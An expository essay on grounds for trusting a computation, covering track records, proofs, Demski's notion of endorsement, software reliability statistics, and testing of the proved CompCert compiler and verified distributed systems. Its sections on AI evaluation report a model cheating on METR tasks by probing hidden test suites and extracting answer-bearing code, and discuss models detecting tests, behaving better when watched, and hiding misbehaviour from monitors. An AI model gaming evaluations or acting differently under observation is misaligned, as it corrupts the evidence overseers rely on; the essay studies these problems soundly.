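# Trusting a computation: reasons it should work, deliberation and self-improvement, compared with track record

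## What is it to trust a computation on its record, and what is it to trust it for a reason?

A computation is any definite procedure that yields answers, such as a computer program, a person's reasoning about a problem, or the reasoning that person will do next year. To trust a computation is to rely on its answers without working them out again. One ground for trust is a track record, which is how well the computation has done on questions whose answers somebody later checked. The other is a reason to expect it to do well, based on how it was built or where it came from. Such a reason might be a proof that it is correct, an understanding of how it works, or the knowledge that it came out of long thought or careful improvement. Logicians, philosophers of knowledge, decision theorists and software engineers have each studied parts of this comparison.

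Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, ask about trust in computations because people may have to rely on AI systems whose answers they cannot check. *Legitimate Deliberation* asks what could lead someone to accept a claim because an AI system made it, and to do so for a good reason rather than because the system is unusually persuasive.

### A program that factors numbers

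Suppose a user enters 323 into a program that finds prime factors, and it outputs 17 × 19. She may trust the answer because the program was right on the last 1,000 numbers, or because she knows its algorithm, which divides the number by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime leaves no remainder. If a number is the product of two smaller ones, the lesser of the two cannot exceed the number's square root. The square root of 323 is just under 18, so the program has to try primes only up to 17, which divides 323.

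These grounds for trust guard against different errors. If the program stores numbers in 32 bits, it will go wrong above 4,294,967,295, and 1,000 successes on smaller numbers would not reveal the problem. The argument about square roots holds for every whole number, but it concerns only the algorithm, so it doesn't show that the programmer typed the algorithm in correctly or that the machine runs it correctly.

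The user can also check the answer without having to trust the program, by multiplying 17 by 19 to get 323 and confirming that both factors are prime, which is easy here. She still relies on her own arithmetic, but that is a much simpler computation than the program's. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering them from their product is so hard that much of the world's encryption depends on that difficulty.

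Many questions have answers that we can't check quickly. If a program outputs 7 as the trillionth decimal digit of π, we can't tell from the digit itself whether it is right, and the natural check is another long calculation by another program that somebody has to trust. For these questions, it matters whether we trust a program on its record or for a reason. A record is also hardest to build for them, because it consists of checked answers.

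### Belief, calibration and sums not yet done

To compare grounds for trust, we need a way to express partial belief, and the usual way is to treat probability as a degree of belief. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.8 considers it fair to risk $4 to win $1 on the claim being true. Feedback is the later arrival of the correct answer, which lets anyone score the earlier probability. A common score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false.

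Calibration is the property that claims given probability *q* turn out true a fraction *q* of the time. More exactly, for every probability *p* and every small margin, the long-run fraction of true claims among those given a probability within that margin of *p* must also lie within that margin of *p*. A forecaster can be calibrated without predicting well. Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and continues to alternate. A forecaster who always gives the next digit a one-half chance of being 1 is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.25. One who always says one-third is miscalibrated and has an average squared error of about 0.28. One who has noticed the pattern makes no error. The miscalibrated forecaster can easily move from one-third to one-half by watching the feedback, but needs an idea to find the pattern.

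Most introductions to probability deal with uncertainty about unobserved facts. The user who has not yet factored 323 is instead uncertain about what a known computation will output, and no further observation of the world would fill the gap. This is called computational uncertainty, or logical uncertainty. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a training programme's profile of a researcher who works on trust between reasoners, offers "computational uncertainty" as a more precise name for what people commonly call bounded rationality.

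We can put numbers on such uncertainty. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln *n* whole numbers near a large *n* is prime, which gives 323 a probability of about 17 per cent. *Legitimate Deliberation* gives this as an example of a starting probability with a rigorous justification. The user then notices that 323 is odd, and her probability doubles to 35 per cent. It rises to 65 per cent when she finds that 323 is not a multiple of 3 or 5, and to about 90 per cent when she rules out 7, 11 and 13. Then she finds that 17 divides it, and the probability drops to zero. Every step was sound, and she learned nothing new about the world, but each step before the last moved her probability further from the truth.

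### Endorsement and deference

Demski has a definition of trust in another's beliefs that does not depend on where the trust comes from. Let *P* be one reasoner's probabilities and *Q* another's. Then *P* endorses *Q* on a claim *X* when

P(X | "Q(X) = q") = q

for each value *q* that *Q* might give. The bar means "supposing that". In words, if *P* supposes only that *Q* gives the claim probability *q*, then *P* gives it *q* too.

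For example, the rules of chess already determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so the only difficulty is working it out. Suppose the user puts the chance at 0.3, and a chess program is about to output either 0.9 or 0.1. She thinks that over 1,000 positions like this one, the program would output 0.9 in 250, of which White could win 225, and 0.1 in the other 750, of which White could win 75. She endorses the program because these win rates, 225 out of 250 and 75 out of 750, match its outputs. Her own 0.3 is the average of the outputs she expects (300 wins in 1,000). If she instead expected White to be able to win 175 of the 250 and 125 of the 750, she would not endorse the program, but she would still find it useful and would treat its 0.9 as 0.7.

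A reasoner can endorse a program that is sometimes wrong, as the program in the example is one time in ten. Endorsement is also asymmetric. Someone who had already done the program's search and arrived at 0.9 would not drop to 0.3 on hearing that the user was at 0.3. This asymmetry makes the notion useful, because a reasoner that could endorse only opinions identical to its own could never learn from anything better informed.

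The quotation marks in the formula matter too, because the program's output is just a number on a screen, which the user has to interpret as a belief about *X*. For example, some chess programs count a draw as half a win. The user could endorse such a program's 0.9 as an expected score but would be wrong to read it as the probability that White wins. The definition also extends to choices. *P* endorses *Q*'s choice, relative to some goal, when *P* would choose the same action when pursuing that goal and supposing only that *Q* chose it.

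So endorsing *Q* amounts to expecting *Q* to be calibrated on claims of this sort. Calibration is a fact about long-run frequencies, and the user's endorsement is her opinion about that fact, which she could have formed from a log of old positions or from knowing how the program searches.

A closely related idea in philosophy is Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which requires a person to endorse her own future opinions. *Legitimate Deliberation* rejects it as a standard for people, because they forget things and are sometimes drunk. Logical inductors, programs that price claims like a market, satisfy a slightly weaker version. The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects on other grounds, arguing in *Evidence* that reflection principles are too strong because they leave no real room for a rational person to be unsure what her own evidence supports. He replaces them with a principle he calls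 Trust, which in its simplest form requires that *X* have probability at least *t*, supposing that the expert gives it at least *t*. An expert who says 0.8 about claims that come true nine times in ten passes this test and fails Demski's. The weaker condition may well be more useful to someone who only wants to know whether to act on advice, since an expert's excess caution is easier to tolerate than excess confidence.

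Endorsement is a belief the user holds now about what is probable given the program's answer, while deference is adopting that answer when it arrives. The two coincide in classical Bayesian theory, where a reasoner who learns something must adopt exactly the probabilities she had assigned conditional on learning it. They can differ in a looser theory that Demski favours, where conditional probabilities only have to predict later beliefs on average. The user may have planned to accept a probability of 0.9 from the program, then see that its winning line begins with a queen sacrifice, and settle at 0.6. *Legitimate Deliberation* does not count this as irrational in itself, since she may not have imagined the case vividly enough. A person can also defer without having endorsed, as a listener may when a fluent speaker wins her over. It is easier to know whether one endorses a source than whether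 one will defer to it, because endorsement doesn't require predicting one's own reactions.

The definition supposes *only* that *Q* gives a certain answer, but how far to trust a computation depends on what else one will hear. For this reason, sources can't always be ranked by which of two a reasoner would follow after hearing both. Suppose program A predicts a hidden coin flip correctly three times in four, program B does so 99 times in 100, and their errors are independent. Program C outputs 1 exactly when B is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A reasoner who hears A and C would follow A, because C alone carries no information about the coin. A reasoner who hears A and B would follow B. But a reasoner who hears B and C should reverse B's answer whenever C outputs 1, and so should not simply follow B.

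### Why an ideal reasoner has no use for longer thought

We have assumed so far that the user does not know what the program will output. That assumption fails for an ideal Bayesian, the standard idealisation in probability theory. Her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, she changes them only by conditioning on observations, and she has unlimited computing power. She assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth from the start, including that 323 is 17 × 19.

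Suppose such a reasoner has the full code and input of a program *Q*. She is then already certain of its output, *q₀*. Conditioning on something certain changes nothing, so P(X | "Q(X) = *q₀*") equals P(X), and she endorses *Q* only if *q₀* was already her own probability for X. She would learn nothing from running *Q*, but she can still learn from a program with a camera attached, because the camera supplies observations that she has not made.

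The same formula is useful for a reasoner with limits. Suppose the chess player at 0.3 is scored by the squared penalty. She expects a penalty of 0.21 if she stays at 0.3, which is the lowest she can expect from any particular number, and 0.57 if she switches to 0.9 now. But she expects a penalty of only 0.09 from the policy of adopting whatever the program outputs. She can therefore rationally prefer the program's belief to her own, even though she prefers no particular number to her own. The argument that a Bayesian must think her own beliefs the best available works only against alternatives she can write out in full, and not against one she knows only by description, such as "the result of this search" or "what I would think after another week".

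Using a method of reasoning is therefore different from having grounds to think it is a good one. Demski calls accepting a method's explicit rules *simple belief*, and accepting whatever would justify those rules *reflective belief*. For example, people who use set theory believe it is consistent, though the theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A simple Bayesian reasons by the laws of probability, and a reflective Bayesian also holds some view that would make this the best way to reason, such as that people gain information only by observing, or that the true hypothesis is among those she considers.

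Such views can be false. A Bayesian might consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads two times in three and that it lands heads one time in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so with probability 1 the odds keep swinging from one side to the other forever. If she notices this, she may prefer to fix the odds at even or, better, to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Updating by Bayes's rule would never lead her to do either. Either would be a change in the reasoner herself, and her grounds for it come from thinking about how she reasons.

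### The grounds sorted

Trusting a program on its track record requires the least understanding, since a user can keep score of a program she cannot explain. A track record can even give her a reason to overrule her own judgment. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic* (2026) considers an agent that keeps a belief after its own self-assessment has accepted a warning that the reasoning behind the belief was faulty. The paper challenges the rule that the agent should give up the belief. The strongest support it identifies for the rule is that an agent unable to tell when its self-assessment is mistaken should normally follow a critic with a reliable track record. Demski argues on his MATS page that track records generalise poorly when the thing observed is intelligent, because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise robust pattern, often on purpose. Unlike a factoring program, a dishonest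 adviser might wait for an important question before giving a wrong answer.

At the other extreme, a user who has proved that every answer the program can give is correct needs no past answers to trust it. According to *Tiling Agents*, trust arises this way between logical agents that share the same axioms, when one agent proves that any conclusion its successors reach will be true. This trust can still fail if the axioms are wrong or if what actually runs differs from what was proved correct.

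Knowledge of the mechanism is more common than proof, but less complete. Someone who knows that a chess program looks 20 moves ahead has good reason to rely on it in a short tactical fight and to doubt it in a slow endgame where the winning plan takes 40 moves. She can predict where it will fail before it has failed there, which she couldn't do from its track record alone. She should still record its results, because if the program is right more often than her understanding of it implies, that understanding needs correcting.

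We may also trust a computation because it came from deliberation, meaning further thinking by a reasoner without new observations of the world. People trust a considered judgement over a snap one for this reason, often without knowing how often either has been right. But not all deliberation deserves trust, and Demski uses the word *legitimacy* for what makes a reasoning process one we should endorse, rather than one we happen to endorse. *Legitimate Deliberation* lists many possible marks of legitimacy, including that the reasoner was trying hard to find the truth, had no conclusion in mind beforehand, and reached a result that stands up to attempts to disprove it. The list also includes a method's success in many other cases, which is a track record. This suggests that reasons and track record are less separate in practice than the factoring example makes them look.

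In self-improvement, a reasoner changes its own procedure because it judges the new one better. The new procedure has no record yet, so the case for it rests on the old reasoner's judgement. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust for this setting: one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a problem for a machine about to rewrite its own code. The machine would want to be sure that every theorem it proves afterwards is true, but it cannot affirm this even of its present reasoning.

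An automatic test for improvements also cannot fully make up for the lack of a record. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable test that always returns a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else, if the candidate programs can refer to the test. Such a test must reject some real improvements or accept some changes that are not improvements.

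## How much can a record of good performance establish?

The factoring program was right on 1,000 numbers in a row. To infer its failure rate from that record, we can assume that the program fails on each number with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the user's later numbers come from the same source as the tested ones. Both assumptions can be false, but we start with them because a record supports less than one might expect even when they hold.

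### A thousand tests without a failure

A program that fails each test with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row. If *p* were 1 per cent, only about one program in 23,000 would pass all 1,000 tests, so the user can dismiss a failure rate that high. If *p* were 0.3 per cent, about one in 20 would pass. Statisticians usually use one in 20 as the cutoff, which makes 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. For any large *n*, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the user therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

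This bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the record. To get a single best estimate, she also needs to assume how probable each value of *p* was before the tests. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. After *n* passes, Bayes's rule then gives *p* a probability density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, whose average is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 passes, the chance that the program fails on the next number is therefore 1 in 1,002. On the same assumptions, the chance that it passes on another *m* numbers in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half for the next 1,000 numbers and about one in 1,000 for the next million.

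Laplace's starting point gives no probability to the program being perfect. Suppose the user instead gives perfection a 50 per cent chance and, like Laplace, spreads the rest evenly over the possible failure rates. After 1,000 passes she should be 99.9 per cent sure that the program is perfect. But testing rules out bad programs much faster than it distinguishes a perfect program from a nearly perfect one. If the only alternative she takes seriously is a fault that shows up on one number in a million, the same 1,000 passes raise her confidence only from 50 to 50.025 per cent, because a program with that fault would almost certainly have passed too.

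### Software that must not fail in a billion hours

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants need far lower failure rates than 0.3 per cent. American aviation guidance around 1990 allowed airliners fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours of operation, although it did not count software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought it unreasonable to exempt software and asked whether anyone could show that a program meets such a requirement.

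They begin with the best result testing can give, a long run with no failures. They assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer starts out knowing nothing about that rate. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is then t₀/(t₀ + t). This is Laplace's result again, in hours instead of tests, and it gives the program an even chance of running as long again as it already has. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free running first, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three times as long.

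In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar figure by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-10⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which will run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Testers running ten copies at once would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a useful estimate. With 10,000 copies the wait falls to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

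Fixing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs tend to improve the program less and take longer to reach. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the program's mean time to failure at that point, and by its 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program with six bugs removed to the reliability that aircraft need. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the program's record before the repair does not fully carry over to the repaired version.

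Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but the whole gain depends on the versions failing independently, and testing for independence at the level required is as hard as the original problem. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system goes with the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would occur about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate were once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely still reveal no joint failure.

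An engineer who already has good grounds for confidence needs less testing, but then nearly all of her final confidence comes from those grounds rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, she wants to be 50 per cent confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand hours. She has to start out 46 per cent confident, and a test with no failures raises that to 50.

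Knowing how the program was built may not give her that confidence, because a method of building software has its own track record, usually a short one. If ten earlier products of the method all met the requirement, Laplace's rule still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. That assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

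### What has changed since 1993

Computers have become much cheaper, which helps most with testing programs that act rarely. Butler and Finelli had already noticed this exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure, at their aircraft standard, falls from over a million years to 16 months. Testing a flight controller can't be sped up this way, because it receives ten or more inputs a second.

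Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had eased the shortage of test data. They cite a proposed British reactor whose protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion demands without a failure. At a tenth of a second each, 100 computers could simulate them in about five weeks. It would still be uncertain whether the simulated demands were realistic and whether the program that marks the answers was correct, and more runs of the same simulator wouldn't settle either question.

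Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on the reliability that testing can support, although people had cited it for a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can practically collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a compatible position, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. If Littlewood and Strigini were rewriting the 1993 paper, they would put more weight on confidence in a claim,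 including the probability that a program has no faults, which a proof can raise in a way that testing cannot.

So the arithmetic of 1993 still holds, and people can now do more testing. The arithmetic also depends on later cases resembling the tested ones, the right answers becoming known, the scoring being correct, and the system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Recent tests of AI models have given reason to doubt each of these assumptions.

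### Later cases that differ from the tested ones

If the factoring program has the 32-bit fault, the bound of 0.3 per cent is still correct for small numbers like those the user tested. But if one in ten of her later numbers is too large for the program, her actual failure rate will be about 10 per cent, and she would not discover this however many more small numbers she tested. She has to assume that later cases will resemble earlier ones, and philosophers since Hume have asked what could justify that assumption.

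Testers try to choose test cases that match real use. Littlewood and Strigini report some success with this in industry, but they note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one setting to the other. Long service doesn't guarantee future reliability either. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

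The problem is harder for AI models because people use them for so many things. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, summarises a model's record as a time horizon. It gives the model tasks that skilled people have also done, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time the people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons in other fields follow similar trends but have different values, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

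Even within the suite, an average can mislead. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. So its odds on a particular two-hour task are often far from even. It may well always succeed at that task or always fail, and the average doesn't show which.

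### Answers that never arrive

A record contains only questions whose answers someone has checked. The factoring program's answers are easy to check, but checking the trillionth digit of π takes another long calculation, and checking advice about a decision ten years ahead may take ten years. If the questions people can check are also the easy ones, a program may have a perfect record on them and still do poorly on the questions that matter most. Butler and Finelli point out that checking also slows the test, since working out whether an answer is right can take longer than producing it.

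METR's tasks show how this limits the record for the strongest models. The longest tasks are the most informative about those models, but also the most expensive to create and to time people on. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Even if a model passed all 31, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 9 per cent. METR runs each task six times, but GPT-5's results show that repeated attempts at one task are far from independent, so the extra runs tighten the bound much less than new tasks would.

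METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent success, which is closer to what a user would want before relying on an unsupervised model. METR would need many more tasks to measure that accurately, most of them very short, and any broken task could distort the result.

### Scores that count the wrong thing

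If the answers are available but the scoring catches only a fraction *c* of failures, 1,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 1,000 × *c* properly scored ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*cn*). A scorer that misses half the failures at random doubles the bound to 0.6 per cent. The bound rises much further if the system under test can learn which failures the scorer misses, because its failures will then be mostly of that kind and *c* will approach zero.

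METR (2026) found a case of this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. Once, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. Another time, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

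METR's standard practice is to count those attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these estimates as a robust measurement.

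The estimates all come from the same evaluation, yet they differ by a factor of more than 20. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to score a cheat. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants to know how often the model will do the job as asked. But it understates what the model could do without cheating, since a model that cheated on a task may have been able to finish it legitimately. METR did conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to do so.

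### Systems that recognise a test

Test results are weaker evidence about a system that can detect tests and behave differently in them. Unlike a bridge, a person may behave differently when watched, and people who test AI models worry that the models may too. Suppose a system misbehaves in some fraction of real cases but behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Then only 100 of 1,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real cases, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If it detects every test, the tests set no upper bound.

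*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's inference that it is being evaluated. It notes that both safety tests and ability tests depend on behaviour under test being informative about behaviour in ordinary use. Several groups have measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

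These scores are well above chance but far from certainty. They also measure only whether a model can spot a test when asked, and a model that can may not think about it otherwise. The method depends on the models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. About 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings came from which model had produced the real-use transcript, which ideally would have made no difference.

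Testers can also look for models that mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in one study. But a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers, and in each one a simple linear measure of internal activity could partly separate test prompts from ordinary conversation. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign of the distinction, and the strength of the internal signal barely helped predict which responses would.

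It is less clear whether models act on noticing that they are being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model, on a model that Apollo had tested. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic then suppressed one internal representation of being tested and saw a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. This suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although an intervention inside a model can have side effects. But when researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of open models, or deleted them, the answers mostly changed little. The models may have settled on their answers before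 making the remarks.

Even the possibility that a model is evading detection changes how one should read a clean record. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to hide it. To judge whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, one would need to know how the developer had trained and monitored it.

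Demski's warning that an intelligent agent can break a robust pattern on purpose goes further, because it applies even if the agent can't spot tests. The dishonest adviser who waits for an important question could answer all the others honestly, tested or not. The bound of 3/*n* would still hold, since one bad answer among many thousands is a low failure rate. But a failure rate counts every case equally, so it is a good guide to harm only if failures are as likely in important cases as in unimportant ones. An agent with aims of its own might choose where to fail, which a faulty program cannot do. For this reason, Demski holds on his MATS page that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it. The argument can rest on assumptions, but whoever makes it has to keep track of them.

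### What records catch

Records are still necessary. Relying on a record requires no theory of how the program works, and the record covers everything that went into producing the answers: the algorithm, the programmer's typing, the compiler and the chip. Large faults show up quickly. Testing can also show that a program meets a modest reliability target, and engineers can sometimes design the larger system so that it needs no more than that. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

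Testing can also expose errors that nobody thought to look for. METR's reviewers found GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits by examining its runs, without having to predict the exploits first. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Each version failed on average only seven times in 10,000, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson could therefore reject, at the 99 per cent level, an assumption used in many reliability calculations for systems with several versions of a program. Independence had seemed a reasonable assumption because the programmers had worked apart. Littlewood and Strigini explain the shared failures partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one team is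 more likely to defeat the next.

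## How do programs trusted for a reason fare when they are tested?

The reason for expecting Knight and Leveson's programs to fail independently was weak. Engineers can sometimes offer a much stronger reason for trusting a program, a mathematical proof that it is correct. Such a proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and shows that the code meets it on every possible input. These proofs are too long for people to check reliably by hand, so a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Several groups have tried to make proved code fail, which no test can do if the specification is right, the proof is valid and the program's surroundings behave as the proof assumes.

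### Random programs for a proved compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. If it mistranslates, a correct program can give wrong answers, and the programmer will find no mistake in her own code. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C language, and its developers proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq. As Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, the theorem is roughly that if CompCert accepts a program, and the program does nothing whose result C leaves undefined, then the translation behaves as the source code should. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof.

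For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing 11 compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. The researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, they took the majority to be right, so they didn't need to know the correct answer in advance. The method requires each program to have only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more where the compiler may choose between options, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

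A majority vote also fails if most compilers make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, though Knight and Leveson's results might lead one to expect shared mistakes. Yang's team suggests that this is because most of the bugs were in the stages that rework a program's internal form, which differs greatly between compilers.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. These faults would have been hard to find through ordinary use. In a separate experiment on a million random programs, the newest version of GCC mistranslated about 54 and the newest LLVM about two. A user who tried 1,000 of those programs would probably have seen no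 mistranslation from either compiler.

CompCert had bugs too. The first that the testers found made a comparison between −1 and a number that is always 0 or 1 come out false instead of true. This bug and five others like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore put −44,432 in a field that holds nothing below −32,768. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such instructions, and it did. The testers also found a handful of crashes.

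Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. The testers were most struck by the absence of bugs in the middle of CompCert, where it optimises the program. The same stage accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC and at least 75 of the 202 in LLVM.

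TCC, another compiler in the study, does far less optimisation than GCC or LLVM and is much buggier, which suggests that CompCert didn't do well just because it is a simpler compiler with fewer features to go wrong. The proof seems to have mattered, since the same project produced both the proved and the unproved parts of CompCert, and the silent mistranslations came from the unproved front end. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the clean record from six years of testing doesn't extend to those features, although much of the proof does.

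### Where later bugs in CompCert lay

Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the known problems in CompCert and two modified versions of it, and found that none were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands and prints the final instructions. In one case, CompCert printed the arguments of a rare arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. In another, a test for overlapping registers was wrong, and the compiler silently produced incorrect code for copying memory on four kinds of processor. They regard these as common software engineering mistakes that systematic testing could catch.

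They also describe errors in CompCert's specification that could have let a developer prove a faulty compiler correct. Some instructions use registers, the processor's small internal stores, as scratch space, and the specification has to list which ones they overwrite. The lists for several processors were incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the missing registers, although the specification didn't rule it out. But if a developer had added an optimisation that did, the new compiler could have produced wrong code despite a valid proof of correctness.

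*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert in control software for nuclear plants. The platform's developers avoid all CompCert extensions that its correctness proof does not cover. To support their trust in the compiler as a whole, they also cite tests on random programs, in which CompCert had a bug rate orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers.

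### Three proved distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when some computers crash or the network loses messages. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which together contain about 108,000 lines of code and proof. The researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another, and ran them while a tool duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in the protocols.

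They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server relied on one call to the operating system to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Verdi also erased the old copy of its saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar depended on a reliable network but sent its updates in a way that allowed messages to be lost or duplicated. A duplicate could then overwrite newer data with older data.

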